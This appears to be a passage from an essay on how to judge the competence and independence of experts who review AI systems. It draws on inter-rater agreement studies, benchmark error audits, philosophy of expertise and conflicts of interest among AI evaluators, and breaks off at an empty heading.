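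Belonging to a respected profession therefore doesn't establish that a reviewer is competent. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the company Forum AI turns experts' reasoning into automated graders. They cite Kahneman and Klein in support, and say that important tasks in health care, intelligence analysis, law and finance arguably meet the two conditions. Perhaps some do, but Shanteau's list of poor performers includes intelligence analysts and stockbrokers, so the company would have to show that each task meets them.

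A security tester who tries to exploit a weakness finds out quickly whether the attack worked. A clinician who grades common errors in notes can compare each draft with the recording. Reviewers of rare harms rarely get such feedback. If a system makes a fatal error once in 10,000 notes, a clinician who reads 300 has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one. Reading 20 a day for 250 working days raises that chance to only about 39%, and a single case would teach her little about what such errors have in common.

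Outcomes also may not show whether a reviewer was right. Suppose a tester warns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company restricts the model. If no attack follows, the warning may have prevented one or may have been a false alarm. A tester who wrongly clears a model may not learn of the mistake for years. Because developers keep replacing their models, the cues that revealed one model's faults may be useless for the next.

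Simulation can supply part of the missing practice. Klein's commanders drew on imagined and simulated fires as well as real ones, and testers can rehearse on models with known faults. This practice is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real task.

### Correcting agreement for chance

When nobody can compare verdicts with outcomes, researchers often ask several experts to judge the same items and measure how often the experts agree. The percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two of the hospital's clinicians each accept or reject the same 100 notes.

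| | Second clinician accepts | Second clinician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician accepts | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| First clinician rejects | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 85 notes. But both accept most notes, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. At these rates, chance would make both accept 0.87 × 0.88, or 76.6%, of the notes and both reject 0.13 × 0.12, or 1.6%. That is 78.1% agreement from luck. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

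kappa = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If the clinicians had accepted the same 40 notes, rejected the same 45, and still disagreed on 15, their agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be about 0.70. *LP-Eval* (2026), a study of AI-written statements of legal rules, calls this the prevalence paradox and uses Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the clinicians in the table, AC1 is about 0.81.

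The AC1 of 0.81 reflects the fact that a second clinician would usually give a note the same verdict. But if the director wants to know whether the clinicians can pick out the bad notes, the kappa of 0.31 is a more useful warning, because they agreed on rejecting only five of the 20 notes that at least one of them rejected. She should ask for the whole table, which takes up little more room than either statistic.

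High agreement on good work can be equally uninformative. The graders in *LP-Eval*, a final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law, had an AC1 of 0.96, but their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two people who rated AI-written summaries of 28 legal issues from 20 court judgments. Their average scores for legal language were 4.89 and 4.79 out of 5. Their AC2, a related statistic, was at least 0.93 for every quality they rated, though according to the study, kappa is unstable on such data. Both pairs may be excellent judges, but they rated almost everything highly, so they had few chances to show that they would recognise poor work.

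### How far doctors agree

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that experts' agreement depends at least as much on the question as on their training. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five AI models answered clinical questions correctly. Their average agreement was between 80% and 89%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.56 and 0.66. The gap between the two measures was largest for two small models that got only about one question in seven right. The physicians agreed little when they rated how difficult the questions were. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure that works for several raters and graded scales, was 0.21.

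Detailed criteria help reviewers agree, but not on every kind of judgment. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three physicians make 1,296 judgments about a model's answers to 159 clinical items. It compared each physician with a reference based on the other two. The average kappa was 0.81, but on the criteria for how the model applied evidence, individual physicians' kappas were between 0.48 and 0.69. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found 77% agreement between physicians on one of its five grading tasks. A developer who says that doctors approved a model's answers should be able to say what the doctors were judging.

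Psychiatrists agreed much less in a study that gave them a fair chance to do well. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues recruited three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, did not know which model wrote each answer, and scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

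The reviewers disagreed most about whether the AI had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, explaining in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, deserved a high mark. A colleague was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Both applied a clear standard consistently, but the practice session had not led them to adopt the same one.

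Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects, suicide and self-harm, but the effect, though real, is modest. On average, scores on answers that might support suicidal thoughts differed from the group's mean by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Disagreement was slightly greater still on answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The study also describes its harm scales inconsistently, first defining 5 as the best score and later treating high scores as signs of greater harm, which makes it hard to accept its claim that the strictest psychiatrist also saw the most danger.

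Three psychiatrists cannot represent their profession, but psychiatrists disagreed with one another before chatbots existed. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard American diagnostic manual in which kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports much higher agreement than the three psychiatrists reached, about 0.77, among clinicians who rated how chatbots handled users at risk of suicide, using categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, clinicians seem to agree more easily on whether an answer was potentially harmful in a defined way than on how empathetic it was on a five-point scale.

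### How far lawyers agree

The legal study closest to an audit is *AIReg-Bench* (2025). Six people with legal training, some of them still students, attended a session on the EU's AI Act and then judged whether excerpts from technical documents complied with it. Three people read each excerpt. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.65, just under the 0.67 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum for drawing conclusions. *AIReg-Bench* describes this as too low for strong conclusions. A company that hires only one lawyer to check its compliance will not see this kind of disagreement.

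For *LEXam* (2025), three experts with Swiss law degrees graded the same 50 exam answers from 0 to 10 after brief instructions. Their scores correlated at 0.70, but a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily was only 0.49. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it can stay high when one grader is consistently harsher than another. The experts' scores differed by 1.95 points on average. *LEXam* presents this as good agreement because it is less than two points, but a gap of that size, such as a 6 from one examiner and a 4 from another, could matter to a student.

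Two licensed Greek lawyers agreed more closely in *GreekBarBench* (2025), with an alpha of 0.74. They gave separate marks for the facts, the legal articles cited and the analysis in answers to 87 bar exam questions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, lists a test of Chinese legal tasks in which the experts' marks correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Separate marks and tighter criteria may explain some of these differences, but the studies also vary in their questions, graders and statistics.

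### What disagreement shows

If each of the hospital's 100 notes has a right verdict, two clinicians who disagree about 15 of them have made at least 15 mistakes between them. They gave 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy is at most 92.5%. The table does not show who made the mistakes, and one clinician might have been right every time. Listening to the recordings of the 15 disputed consultations would probably show who was wrong in each case.

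Reviewers can also disagree about the standard itself. The psychiatrists who differed over what an AI should say about its limits would not have reached agreement by reading the answers more carefully. Someone has to choose the standard. Low agreement is a useful sign that nobody has, but it does not show that either psychiatrist is incompetent.

Companies can raise agreement among reviewers by writing the standard down. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed senior specialists, drafted written standards and revised them wherever raters kept disagreeing. Two experts then judged the quality of news sources in AI answers and reached alphas of 0.83 and 0.69. The alpha for political neutrality was 0.72. Forum AI also screens its experts on ambiguous cases and on cases it has already scored, so it knows more about its reviewers than most clients do about theirs. But the company produced these figures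 about its own method, and experts who follow a mistaken standard will agree on the mistake.

There is still some evidence that consistency improves accuracy. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. The models were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a model gives the same answer to the same case every time.

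Many developers do not report reviewer agreement. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training AI with human feedback, most of which left it out of their methods sections. The hospital director may therefore have to ask the vendor for the figure, and there won't be one if only one of the three clinicians read each draft.

### Errors in tests that experts wrote

Experts who check one another's work can also miss the same mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. The answers are definite enough for a computer to mark, which makes it a very favourable setting for experts. Yet in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A flaw in a problem's wording might not affect its answer, so 42% of the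 marks were not necessarily wrong. But wherever the answer key was wrong, a model that solved the problem would have lost the mark.

OpenAI found similar trouble in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that professional developers had screened in 2024 to remove unfair ones. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or a sixth of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Because the audit covered only tasks that models often failed, it could not measure how many tests accepted bad solutions. OpenAI also develops models that take the test, so it stood to gain from showing that some of their failures were undeserved. The company audited SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, in the same year and found errors there too.

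The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified had to imagine what a correct solution might look like. Later auditors could study many real attempts, including correct ones that the tests had rejected. The original screeners may have been competent programmers who lacked the feedback that would have exposed their mistakes.

A published correction is mixed evidence of competence, because it shows that the experts were wrong, sometimes very often, but also that somebody went back to check. Someone choosing between two test-writers should not automatically prefer the one with no known errors, because that one may never have checked for them.

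### Forecasts of AI progress

Reviewers are often also asked to make forecasts, for example about whether any model will acquire a dangerous ability within the next year. Forecasts can give outsiders an unusually clear record of a reviewer's accuracy, because anyone can later compare the prediction with the result. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records on earlier questions. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, it concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

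This result gives people who rely on a reviewer a reason to separate her findings about the system she tested from her predictions about later versions. If the vendor replaces the model behind the hospital's notes, the clinicians' count applies only to the old model, even if they are confident that the new one will be similar. The result does not show that experts know less about AI than other people, or that every expert on the panel did badly, since a median can hide individuals who forecast well. It would be worth finding out who they were.

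An expert's forecast that a dangerous ability is several years away needs particular care. If experts have been underestimating progress and a company plans its safeguards around that date, the ability may arrive before the safeguards are ready.

Forecasters can improve. Goldfarb and colleagues point to Tetlock's later work, in which people who used structured methods and regularly compared their predictions with events did much better than experts who relied on unaided judgment. AI testers could make the same comparison with little effort. Before each evaluation, they could write down the probability that the model will complete each task, then publish the list afterwards and keep adding to it. After a few dozen evaluations, a reader who knew nothing about AI could check whether models had completed about 70% of the tasks that the testers gave a 70% chance.

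## Standing within a profession or practice

A list of past forecasts can show how often a reviewer is right, but only about claims that someone else can check. Suppose a patient comes to renew her blood pressure tablets and mentions in passing that she has started sleeping downstairs. The hospital's AI system drafts a note that gives the right drug, dose and follow-up date and contains nothing false, but leaves out the remark. One of the clinicians marks the omission as a serious error, because a patient who avoids the stairs may have heart failure, and the next doctor needs to know.

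The medical director can confirm from the recording that the patient made the remark, but not whether it belonged in the note. A complete transcript would be more accurate than any note but much less useful. The clinician is applying a standard of what a good note contains, which she learned from other clinicians. Anyone who accepts her verdict relies on both her accuracy and her standing among them.

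### MacIntyre's account of practices

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) uses the word "practices" for activities that maintain standards of this kind. A practice is a complex, socially established activity in which people cooperate and try to meet standards of excellence that partly define the activity. In doing so they achieve what he calls internal goods, and they extend both their abilities and their understanding of what the activity is for. MacIntyre counts chess, architecture, farming and physics as practices, but not tic-tac-toe, bricklaying or planting turnips.

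Internal goods are those that a person can get only by taking part in a practice. MacIntyre's example is a child who doesn't want to learn chess but plays because an adult gives her candy, with extra if she wins. As long as candy is her only reason to play, she has reason to cheat whenever she can get away with it. If she comes to enjoy the analysis and the contest, cheating would deprive her of what she plays for. Candy is an external good, like money, power and prestige, because she could get it in other ways. A clinician who grades drafts only for the fee has a similar reason to skim them.

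Beginners cannot yet recognise a practice's internal goods, so they have to trust people who can. MacIntyre accepted that a practice's standards are open to criticism, but he thought nobody could enter a practice without first accepting the best standards its members had reached so far. Someone who trusts his own ear from the start will never learn to hear what is good in Bartók's last quartets. *Practices, Governance, and Politics* (Sinnicks, 2014) calls practices "cognitively closed" because people without experience of one do not know enough to judge the work or those who do it. *Exclusion and Legitimacy* (Kazakov, 2021) gives the example of electric guitars built to the same design, which look much alike but differ greatly in quality, and recognising that quality takes experience of the craft.

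MacIntyre's account of the virtues supports a kind of deference that does not depend on accuracy scores, though he was not asking when to believe an expert. The hospital could delete important remarks from 20 notes and count how many deletions a reviewer catches, as it could with altered doses. But a clinician would first have to identify the important remarks, so the test would depend on the profession's standard.

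Professional standing is a reason to defer only where the profession has a shared standard. The psychiatrists who disagreed about what a chatbot should tell its users were all certified, so their standing gave no reason to prefer one psychiatrist's marks over another's. The director could ask her clinician whether colleagues at other hospitals would also mark the missing remark as serious. If they would, the verdict rests on more than the clinician's own authority.

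The director should also ask whose standard the clinician is applying. The Council of Europe's *Professional ethics in medicine* counts medicine as a practice in MacIntyre's sense because the profession governs itself and defines and upholds standards of good care. Self-government alone is weak evidence, since a cartel also governs itself. MacIntyre distinguishes practices from the institutions that house them, such as hospitals, which must pursue money and other external goods. Doctors write notes partly to justify a bill or to protect themselves in court. If a clinician marks a draft down because it lacks a phrase an insurer requires, the hospital may want to know, but she is no longer judging whether the note would help the next doctor.

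### People who can do the work and people who can discuss it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as designing an experiment or treating a patient. People with interactional expertise can discuss the work fluently with those who do it, but cannot do it themselves. They gain this fluency by talking with practitioners for a long time. Reading the journals is not enough, partly because journals do not show which papers the field ignores.

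Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested his own knowledge of their field. He and a physicist in the field each wrote answers to seven questions about it, and nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven could not tell which set came from the physicist, and the other two chose Collins's. He could talk about detectors as the physicists did, though he could not build one.

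Collins and Evans think people with this fluency can often make sound judgements about a field. This is hard to reconcile with Sinnicks's reading of MacIntyre, on which people without experience of a practice cannot judge it. Collins's test does not settle the disagreement, because it involved one unusually experienced outsider and a handful of written questions. Answering questions as physicists would is also easier than finding the flaw in a design that no physicist has yet criticised.

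An AI tester who has worked alongside the hospital's doctors for years could compare drafts with recordings and find wrong doses. She could also ask the clinicians good questions about how they classified errors. She would probably not notice that a patient's sleeping downstairs mattered, because doctors learn to notice this by treating people with heart failure. A tester who has only read medical papers lacks even interactional expertise, and the hospital should not rely on her grades for anything beyond plain mismatches between draft and recording.

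A physician has the opposite difficulty. She can contribute to medicine, so she can say that the omission was serious. But why the system left out the remark, how often it will do so, and whether an update will make things worse are questions about AI. Her clinical experience may even mislead her. A junior doctor who writes fluent, well-organised notes has usually understood the patient, but an AI system can write such notes after missing the main point. She might learn to discuss these systems well by working with engineers, but the director should still want an engineer's opinion of the cause.

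The obvious remedy is to have domain experts and data scientists work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of writing on AI audits, mentions a 2020 radiology study that proposed having a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed. The radiologist could say what the system had missed and how much it mattered, while the data scientist looked for a pattern in the misses. Neither would have to do the other's job, but each would need to learn enough of the other's vocabulary to know when to interrupt.

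### Whether experts need the public's recognition

Members of a profession largely decide among themselves whom to recognise as experts. In 2025 the philosophy journal *Diametros* printed an exchange about whether that recognition is enough. It began with Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik's *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, which had appeared online in 2023.

The main case dates from September 2021, when the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for healthy children aged 12 to 15. The committee thought the benefit to the children's health was too small, given the uncertain risk of heart inflammation. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did recommend it. Both bodies were recognized by their peers, so a parent could not use that recognition to choose between them.

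Giubilini and colleagues conclude that recognition by other experts may be necessary for expertise but cannot be sufficient. They argue that on matters that affect the public, nobody is an expert without the trust of the relevant public. They define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information in their field. They reject the idea that experts are simply people who hold more true beliefs, because we would already need to know the truth to identify them. In their view, experts deserve trust when they are open about uncertainty, disagreement with colleagues and the values behind their advice.

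Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that expert authority does not require public trust. A person with a better view of something is a better source on what is there even if nobody believes her, as with Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whose true prophecies were ignored. Watson also asks how many people would have to trust someone to make him an expert, and whether creationists and biologists would both have authority if the public trusted them equally.

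Watson accepts that expertise needs trust, but he means trust among experts. Scientists cannot repeat every experiment they build on, so they rely on training, independent review and one another's reputations. He considers a consensus formed through years of such scrutiny much stronger evidence than a majority vote, and thinks public approval adds nothing to it. He takes an example of the public getting it wrong from Collins. In 1995, Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Environmental groups objected, with support from some academics, and Shell dismantled it on land. According to Collins, all parties later accepted that sinking it would have been better for the environment.

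He also doubts that openness reliably earns trust. When hackers released emails by climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, many readers took ordinary scientific shop talk as evidence of fraud. And a dishonest speaker can imitate humility and candour.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Giubilini and colleagues define authority. If authority is the extent to which people trust an expert, an expert whom nobody trusts has none. Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, thinks it obvious that an expert must be trustworthy but false that an expert must actually be trusted. His distinction is more useful for discussing reviewers, since popularity doesn't improve a tester's methods.

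Giubilini and colleagues are still right that peers cannot settle everything. Other testers can judge how well someone answers the field's questions, but those may not be the questions that the people affected need answered. Testers may admire a colleague's work on how long a model can write software without help, while a school wants to know whether the model will confidently mislead a ten-year-old. Watson accepts a version of this point. He mentions disability activists' complaints that doctors seldom ask disabled people whether medical initiatives help them, and he would include people with relevant experience in discussions of what to do.

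### How AIDS activists changed the standards

*Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein's study of American AIDS activists, describes a better-documented case. In the late 1980s, patients with few treatments available joined drug trials as their best hope of getting one. Many trials gave some participants a placebo, admitted only patients with narrowly defined medical histories, and barred participants from taking other medicines, sometimes including ones that prevented deadly infections. Some patients had their capsules analysed to learn whether they were getting the drug. Others shared their pills or lied about what else they were taking.

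The researchers had excellent standing in their profession, and their trial designs were clean by its standards. But the activists knew how participants were behaving, so they knew the data were less clean than they looked. They taught themselves virology and statistics, and argued that looser rules would make trials more humane and give doctors better information about real patients. Some statisticians and clinicians already held similar views. By the early 1990s activists had seats on committees of the government's AIDS trials network, and researchers had begun to admit a wider range of patients and let participants take other medicines.

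Both sides of the *Diametros* exchange could claim this case. It supports Giubilini and colleagues because the researchers' peers had approved designs that overlooked the people the research was for. It also fits Watson's view, because the activists won by learning the researchers' language and giving reasons the researchers recognised as good. Public pressure got the activists a hearing, but it probably would not have been enough alone. Collins and Evans would call what the activists learned interactional expertise. The activists also had knowledge to contribute from living with the disease and taking part in the trials.

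Epstein also describes how their success divided the activists. Those who learned the science grew apart from those who hadn't, and women and people of colour complained that the leading activists neglected their concerns. Joining the practice also changed some activists' minds. In 1994 one group asked regulators to require a larger trial before approving a promising new drug, and other activists were furious.

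Patients may have something similar to contribute to the hospital's review. In a 2020 survey by Sigall Bell and colleagues, about one in five American patients who had read their doctors' notes reported a mistake, and about 40% of those patients thought it was serious. Some were surely wrong about what counts as a mistake, but a patient can notice that a note describes an operation she never had. The director would be asking these patients for facts about the notes, not for a decision about which risks to accept, which is a panel's job.

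### Professions that fail their own standards

Professions also protect their own interests. In the 1960s the American Medical Association, the largest body of American doctors, set out to eliminate chiropractic and told its members that working with chiropractors was unethical. In 1987 a federal judge ruled in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* that this was an illegal boycott. She accepted that the doctors were motivated mainly by genuine concern for scientific care, but found they had not shown that this concern was reasonable throughout, or that a less restrictive policy could not have met it. A rule can protect both patients from bad treatment and doctors from competition, and the doctors who enforce it may not distinguish the two effects. Clinicians who grade an AI system that could take over some of their work may have the same difficulty.

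A whole field can also do poor work while its members think highly of one another. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hair under a microscope. They were trained, senior colleagues vouched for them, and courts accepted their testimony. Any examiner asked to assess a colleague would probably have found him competent. But in 2015 the FBI announced the first results of a review of old cases, which found erroneous statements in at least 90% of the trial transcripts analysed. Of 28 examiners, 26 had given testimony or submitted reports containing such statements. DNA testing, which came from outside the field, had exposed some of the wrongful convictions that prompted the review.

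MacIntyre's account gives outsiders something to look for in such cases. People who care about doing an activity well have reason to welcome correction, and Sinnicks lists honesty in giving and receiving criticism among the virtues a practitioner needs. So it is a bad sign when members suffer for disagreeing. Giubilini and colleagues say that some experts kept quiet about their doubts over COVID-19 vaccines for low-risk groups, and that prominent American regulators resigned after the government authorised boosters for healthy young adults without further data. When a profession appears united, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether its members agree or have stopped arguing.

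The problem may also lie with institutions. Popa's (2025) *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, another reply in *Diametros*, shifts the question from whether experts are trustworthy to whether institutions are. This is useful for someone choosing a reviewer, because if a good clinician works for a company that discards awkward results, her report will be misleading however carefully she reads the notes.

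### Whether AI evaluation is a practice yet

AI evaluation has some of the features of a practice. Evaluators have begun to look for errors in published tests, including their own, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Some care about finding out what a model can do, whoever is paying. But the field has had little time to agree on what good work looks like, and Davis and colleagues found few signs of agreement in the part they examined.

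One review covered audits that look beyond the AI model itself to how it works with other software, users and its surroundings. A hospital would need this kind of audit, since a sound model can still do harm if the software files its notes under the wrong patient. The review started with 4,259 documents and kept 58, and about a third of those 58 dealt with health care. Almost two-thirds (65.5%) only proposed or outlined an approach and did not apply an existing one. The 58 documents described more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities for auditors to assess.

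The lack of a defined auditor matters more for standing, because nobody can have recognised standing in a role that has not been agreed. Over half of the documents specified no explicit auditor role. Only 44.8% used the word "auditor", and those seldom mentioned what position, qualifications or skills the auditor should have. Responsibility was often spread across several people, with an average of three different roles per document, and nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

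These figures describe a particular body of writing, not the whole field. Davis and colleagues stopped searching in November 2024, before much of the recent growth in outside testing, and mainly used academic databases, which may miss work by companies and community groups. Less than a third of the documents dealt with general-purpose or generative AI, so the figures provide little evidence of how well METR or Apollo Research works. They do show that a hospital can learn very little about who checked what from the word "audit" in a vendor's brochure.

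"AI evaluation" may also be too broad to count as a single practice. Sinnicks makes this point about management by comparing it with sport, which is not a practice although particular sports are. People who break into computer systems to test them have decades of shared techniques and criticise one another's work in public. A security tester who examines an AI system brings this standing with her. A biologist who grades a model's answers about viruses brings her standing in biology, so she has a strong claim to be believed when she says a protocol would work, but a weaker one when she predicts what a novice could do with it. Testing whether a model is deceiving its developers has no older profession to draw on, and few people outside a handful of groups know enough to criticise the results.

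If practices are closed to outsiders, evaluators are best placed to say whether their own work has become one, but they would also gain money and prestige if everyone believed it had. An outsider can still ask whether evaluators publish their methods, and whether a newcomer's correction has ever persuaded a leading group to change. Watson trusts medicine because of its many checks, and advises non-experts to put less trust in fields with fewer. In a field this small, the people who vouch for a tester may have trained or worked with her, or may hope to hire her, so a client should find out how they know her before relying on their praise.

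## Checking a reviewer's independence

A client should also ask what ties a reviewer has to the company whose system she is judging. The three clinicians who approved the note-drafting system may be skilled and respected, but they may have counted only six serious errors partly because the vendor who hired them hoped for a low number. The team at the other hospital, which counted 19, could have its own stake if its employer sells a rival product.

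Nobody can inspect a reviewer's motives, but a client can ask about the circumstances that shape them: who chose her, who pays her, how much of her income comes from the company, whether she owns shares in it, where she has worked and hopes to work, whom she knows at the company, and whether she needs it to invite her back.

### Selection and payment

A company that chooses its own reviewer can get a favourable verdict even from an honest one. For example, the psychiatrists who graded chatbot answers had different standards, so a developer who knew those standards could hire the most lenient psychiatrist.

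The vendor can also keep asking reviewers until one approves its system. If half of all competent reviewers would approve a borderline system, a vendor that asks three of them has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one approval to publish. The director should therefore ask how many reviewers the vendor approached, and whether any of them wrote a report that the vendor did not publish.

Being paid by the vendor gives a reviewer a reason to please it, and she can do so without lying. A clinician who wants another contract may judge every ambiguous draft, such as the one that recorded "chest discomfort", in the vendor's favor. If 13 of the 300 drafts were ambiguous, that leniency could explain the whole difference between six errors and 19.

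The same fee matters more to a reviewer with few other sources of income. A clinician who reads drafts on top of a hospital salary can afford to lose the vendor as a client, but a small consultancy that earns half its income from the vendor can't. Donations can create a milder dependence. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees provided 32% of the nonprofit's revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted gifts from their personal holdings, while the AI companies themselves gave nothing.

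Those donors are individuals, and no manager can threaten to stop their gifts the way a client can cancel a contract. But Transluce will now review OpenAI's tests, and the larger share of its money came from people who work for OpenAI's chief rival. Any pressure from those donors would be to judge OpenAI harshly. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose funding from a developer's competitors because of this kind of conflict. The policy counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave the money, so the percentages would leave out a gift from someone who had left a month earlier and still held a fortune in the company's shares.

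A reviewer may also earn money from the company it reviews in other ways. In December 2025 Accenture, now one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help large firms adopt Claude. Any evaluation fee must be tiny beside Accenture's total income, but a damaging report on Claude would make the group's services harder to sell.

### Shares, jobs and friendships

Owning shares in an AI company ties a reviewer's wealth to the company's reputation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. A reviewer who owned a hundred-thousandth of the company would have shares worth about $9.7 million on paper, and would lose about $97,000 if a bad report lowered the share price by 1%. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include having no equity and no financial or operational dependence. The equity rule can be hard to meet because, as *A Plan to Fund Independent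 Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out, some reviewers will come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares straight away.

Former employees make valuable reviewers because they know how a laboratory works and where it might hide a problem, but they may also have absorbed its assumptions. Someone who spent three years treating a test as good enough may not think to question it as an outside reviewer. The prospect of a future job can matter as much as a past one. AI companies recruit from a small pool of specialists, and a tester who hopes to join one may hesitate to embarrass it. She could also try harder to find flaws, since a clever attack on a company's defences is a good way to impress it.

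Friendship can bias a reviewer in less visible ways. A reviewer who has dinner with a company's engineers will hear their explanation of a bad result before she writes about it, and will believe it more easily than a stranger would. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some laboratory staff. SE Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) quotes this disclosure, praises METR's candour, and argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

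The new arrangements may strengthen such ties. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Working beside the company's staff will help them understand what they see, but it will also make the people they judge something like colleagues.

### Being invited back

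A reviewer who takes no money from a company may still need its permission to do the review. METR labels each entry in its list of risk assessments and model evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and 19 of the 22 entries up to September 2026 are partnerships. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers released for anyone to download, so the list includes no evaluation of a closed American model done without the developer's cooperation.

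*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts evaluators as controlling their resources only if the provider cannot withdraw those resources at its discretion. By this definition, evaluators usually control philanthropic grants but only partly control free computing credits from an AI company. The paper also cites Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry's influence on research, who argues that researchers who depend on companies' infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk, even if nobody censors them.

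Such pressure can affect a review long before anyone drafts its conclusions, even if every sentence in the final report is true. A tester might choose a question the company will find interesting over one it will find threatening, or describe a flaw privately but leave it out of the summary.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the reviewed party chooses and pays its reviewer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor. The auditor measures the plant's emissions several times a year and reports to the pollution regulator. Under the ordinary rules, the plant picked the auditor, negotiated the price and paid.

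*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment in which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change those rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants, and each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings came close to the engineers'. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

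Under the ordinary rules, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The improvement held when the economists compared the same auditors under the two sets of rules, so it did not depend on finding more honest people.

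The reform also led the plants it covered to cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose if the regulator had accurate figures.

Because the researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors from a pool, without repeat measurements to check their work, might have achieved much less, since auditors with no client to please could still save money by inventing readings.

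### Bias that people don't notice

Gujarat's auditors presumably knew when a number they wrote down was false. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, examines whether a conflict of interest also changes what people believe. The researchers gave participants the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some participants played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side.

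The auditors valued the company publicly and also gave a private estimate, which could earn them money if it came close to the judgement of impartial experts. Both valuations favoured their own side. In a version of the experiment that Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2002, the sellers' auditors gave estimates that averaged 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased figures, so someone in that position could sincerely swear that the client had not influenced her.

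### How far the experiments apply to AI

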